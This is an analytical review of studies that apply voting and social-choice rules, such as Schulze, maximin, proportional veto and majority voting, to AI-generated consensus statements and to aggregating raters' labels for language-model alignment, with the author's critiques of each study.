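The Schulze rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. When majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of pairwise victories, rating each chain by its narrowest victory. It is therefore a form of majority rule and would select P in the worked example.

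Tessler and colleagues tested the system in a citizens' assembly and found that members' views moved towards a common position. This is evidence about the whole process, in which people also read and criticised statements, so it doesn't show that the Schulze rule caused the convergence or that another rule would have produced less.

The researchers also examined whether minority opinions affected the winning statements. They split each group by whether members had initially agreed or disagreed with a position on the topic. They then converted every opinion and the winning statement into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the statement. Minority opinions tended to carry noticeable weight.

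Chooi and colleagues object that this holds only on average, while the Schulze rule lets even a slight majority override a minority in any particular group. That seems right. An opinion can also change a statement's wording without changing what the statement recommends. For example, "Some of us worry about cost, but we support the plan" mentions the minority's concern but still recommends what the majority wants.

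Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply maximin while a statement is being written. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Blair and Larson represent each person with a language model instructed with that person's opinion, and treat the probability it gives a token as the person's support for that token. For example, a statement about car-free streets might continue with "everywhere" or "gradually". One person's model gives these probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and another's gives them 0.05 and 0.2. "Everywhere" has the higher average (0.325 against 0.2), but maximin favours "gradually" because its lowest probability is higher (0.2 against 0.05).

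A person's score for a complete statement is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The system searches for the statement with the highest minimum score across all the people, either by looking several tokens ahead or by developing several partial statements at once. Blair and Larson report that the system's statements suited the least satisfied person better than those from other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

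This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing maximin and majority voting directly. But the two systems also write their statements differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the selection rule. Language models also stood in for the people, and a real person may accept a sentence they would never have written. The score also favours short statements, because an additional token can never raise it.

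### A veto in proportion to numbers

Chooi and colleagues propose replacing the Schulze rule with Moulin's proportional veto, which would let bloc B block P. In the simplest version, people take turns in random order striking out the statement they like least, until one remains. A coalition can block a statement if its share of the voters plus the share of statements that all its members prefer to that one exceeds 100%.

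They measure how well a statement represents common ground by its critical ε, the largest amount by which any coalition exceeds this threshold. In the worked example, bloc B is 30% of the evaluators and prefers 75% of the candidates to P, so P's critical ε is 5 percentage points. Q's is 0, R's is 10 and S's is 15. Lower is better, so this measure ranks the majority's choice, P, above maximin's choice, R. It protects groups in proportion to their size rather than protecting the worst off.

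The main experiment used simulated voters. GPT-5-mini played 100 fictional Americans, wrote a statement for each of them on a topic and ranked all 100 statements from each one's point of view. The researchers then gave each rule only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. They repeated this on six topics and also asked GPT models to pick a statement without using a voting rule.

| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Environment |
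|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Schulze | 1.08 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 2.33 | 0.86 |
| Plurality | 8.65 | 4.60 | 1.42 |
| GPT, shown the 20 statements | 0.38 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| GPT, also shown the voters' rankings | 1.43 | 3.65 | 0.75 |
| Random choice | 6.09 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The figures are average critical ε in percentage points. Plurality, though widely used, did worse than a random choice on all six topics. The proportional veto's success is less surprising, because the measure comes from the same theory as the rule. The experiment doesn't show which rule gave voters the highest average satisfaction or the best worst case.

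When GPT was given everyone's rankings, its choices got worse on the three most polarising topics and better on the other three. Giving a model these rankings is therefore a poor substitute for applying a rule to them.

GPT models that wrote new statements did well when the voters held varied opinions, but not when all of them were conservative. On abortion, a model given no information about the conservative voters had a critical ε of 27.8 points, worse than the 17.5 for a random statement and the 0.1 for the proportional veto. Giving the model descriptions of the voters reduced its figure to 10.7. A statement that a model generates as a reasonable middle position may suit the general population but not the group that has to accept it.

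Chooi and colleagues also compared the voting rules on real rankings, including some from the Habermas Machine experiments, Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest. The rules came in the same order as with simulated voters, with the Borda count best among the standard rules and plurality worst. This makes the pattern less likely to be an artefact of the simulation.

One of their examples shows how the Schulze rule and the veto differ. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements that voters regard as interchangeable and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze rule selects the insult because it treats the 99 neutral statements much like one. Under the proportional veto, a 49% minority can block the insult because its members prefer the other 99% of the statements. Since the veto depends on the list of candidate statements, whoever configures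 the model helps decide what each group can block.

### Which compromises seem right to people

Moore and colleagues asked people to judge the rules' choices directly. They told American adults, recruited online, to imagine a health department considering three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, for example by shortening their wait for an appointment. Participants chose the "best compromise"; 102 saw charts of the benefits, and another 102 saw only the numbers.

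When the sum and the Nash product ranked different proposals highest, most people chose the Nash product's proposal. In each version with charts, it received between 67% and 76% of the 216 answers, while the sum's proposal received between 11% and 18%. Without charts, the figures were 54% and 17%. The preference was strong even when the only chart showed each proposal's total benefit as an area, which should have favoured the sum's proposal.

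The version without charts is weaker evidence because many participants seem to have struggled with it. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% chose it, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

The main scenarios also can't separate the Nash product from maximin, because they used only benefits of 1, 51 and 101. With equal-sized groups, the sum and the product can have different outright winners only if one proposal gives the groups 1, 101 and 101 and another gives each of them 51. The first has the higher sum (203 to 153), and the second has the higher product (132,651 to 10,201). The second also wins under maximin, and anyone who simply likes equal shares would choose it too.

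Moore and colleagues found the same trend with benefits drawn from the full range of 1 to 101, and people also strongly preferred the product to the minimum. They cite earlier experiments in which people chose the highest total over the highest minimum. In the veil-of-ignorance experiments, by contrast, people were more likely to help the disadvantaged when they didn't know their own position. The wording and the available options seem to affect what people choose, so none of these results establishes a general preference for one rule.

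Moore and colleagues also tested a relative of the variance-penalised score. It subtracts a penalty based on the average gap between groups:

(1 − α) × total benefit − α × average gap.

People preferred the Nash product's proposal at every value of α where the two rules disagreed. At α = 1, only the gap between groups matters, so a proposal that gives every group 1 would beat one that gives them 51, 101 and 101. The same defect lets S beat R, and it is reassuring that people rejected such choices.

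The participants were judging benefits to imaginary groups and had nothing at stake. Someone in the group that receives 1 might judge the compromise differently. The benefits were also measured in days, minutes, years or dollars, which are easier to compare between people than ratings of a principle.

### Majority labels in training

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested what happens when developers settle raters' disagreements before training. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to gender-related prompts. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

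The researchers used the toxicity ratings to create five training sets, each of which handled disagreement differently. They trained seven language models on each set by direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the models' answers, and its scores agreed with expert human judgements 85% of the time.

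| Training data | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First person's rating only | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority views.

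The amount of data could explain part of the difference. There were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers, so keeping every rating could provide about three times as many training examples as keeping one label per answer. Only about 15% of answers had unanimous ratings, which may explain why training only on those answers had so little effect. The proposal to remove divisive examples from training would discard most of this dataset if it were applied to all of them.

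Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting, since both produce one label per answer, and averaging still did much better. But three people rating on a five-point scale often don't produce a majority. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5, for example, average 3 but have no majority. The majority labels may therefore have covered fewer answers or depended on an arbitrary way of breaking ties.

Averaging also did about as well as keeping every rating, even though it replaces people's different judgements with one number. The benefit may therefore come more from using the strength of people's ratings than from preserving their disagreement. This reading is supported by another experiment, in which the researchers kept every rating but reduced the five-point scale to two points, and the drop in toxicity shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

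The choice of raters also mattered. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than models trained on men's, but the difference (0.035) was less than half that between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote (0.084).

Lower toxicity is a reasonable aim, but it doesn't measure fairness between raters. If a minority thought the models were becoming too cautious, reducing toxicity further would go against their wishes. Ali and colleagues did not test maximin or a variance penalty, and their results come from one topic and two countries.

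### Choosing the most stable rule

A developer who can't decide between rules might choose the one that gives the most consistent results. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, propose randomly splitting the evaluators into two groups many times, applying each rule to both groups, and keeping the rule whose two results differ least on average. They measure the difference between two rankings by counting the pairs of candidates that appear in opposite orders, with half a point for each tied pair. The same procedure could compare single winners instead of rankings.

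Berker and colleagues' method is based on the idea that a result should not depend too much on who happened to take part. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS gave the same papers to two panels of reviewers, and the panels disagreed about more than half of the accepted papers. The researchers applied their method to peer review, contests and elections, and report that it sometimes found rules much more consistent than those in use. When they simulated rankings by adding errors to a correct answer, using a known statistical model, the method selected the rule best suited to recovering that answer.

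A rule that always selects P, whatever anyone thinks, would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues consider only rules that treat all candidates alike and all evaluators alike. The half-point for ties prevents a rule from scoring well by declaring every candidate equal.

These safeguards don't make a stable rule fair. If the worked example had 1,000 evaluators in the same proportions, majority rule would select P in both halves almost every time, but the 300 members of bloc B would still get a principle they rate at 1.

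With only ten evaluators, majority rule does better than maximin on this test. If the evaluators are split into two groups of five, majority rule selects P in both groups about 48% of the time, while maximin never selects the same candidate in both. Under maximin, the group with bloc C's only member always selects R. The other group selects Q, or P if all its members are from bloc A. Maximin fails because one person's objection can change its result, which is also how it protects a minority of one.

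Testing whether a rule's result is stable across samples of people is more useful when evaluators are estimating the same fact, because a result that changes with each sample is then probably unreliable. When evaluators disagree about values, a developer could use the test to find out whether the panel is too small for the chosen rule. If maximin's result keeps changing, recruiting more people may be better than switching to majority rule.

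### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies applied majority rule, maximin and a variance-penalised score to the same people's ratings. In the direct comparisons with real participants, Bakker and colleagues tested maximin against the average and the Nash product, and Ali and colleagues tested majority voting against the average.

The closest test of majority voting against maximin is Blair and Larson's comparison with the Habermas Machine. That comparison used simulated people and changed other things besides the rule. Moore and colleagues tested both the minimum and a penalty for inequality, but they compared each with the Nash product, and their penalty used gaps instead of variance. None of the studies compared majority rule with a penalty for disagreement.

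A direct test would need the same people to rate every candidate, including some that divide them. The members of each of Bakker and colleagues' groups did rate all the same candidates, but the model wrote those statements to avoid dividing people.
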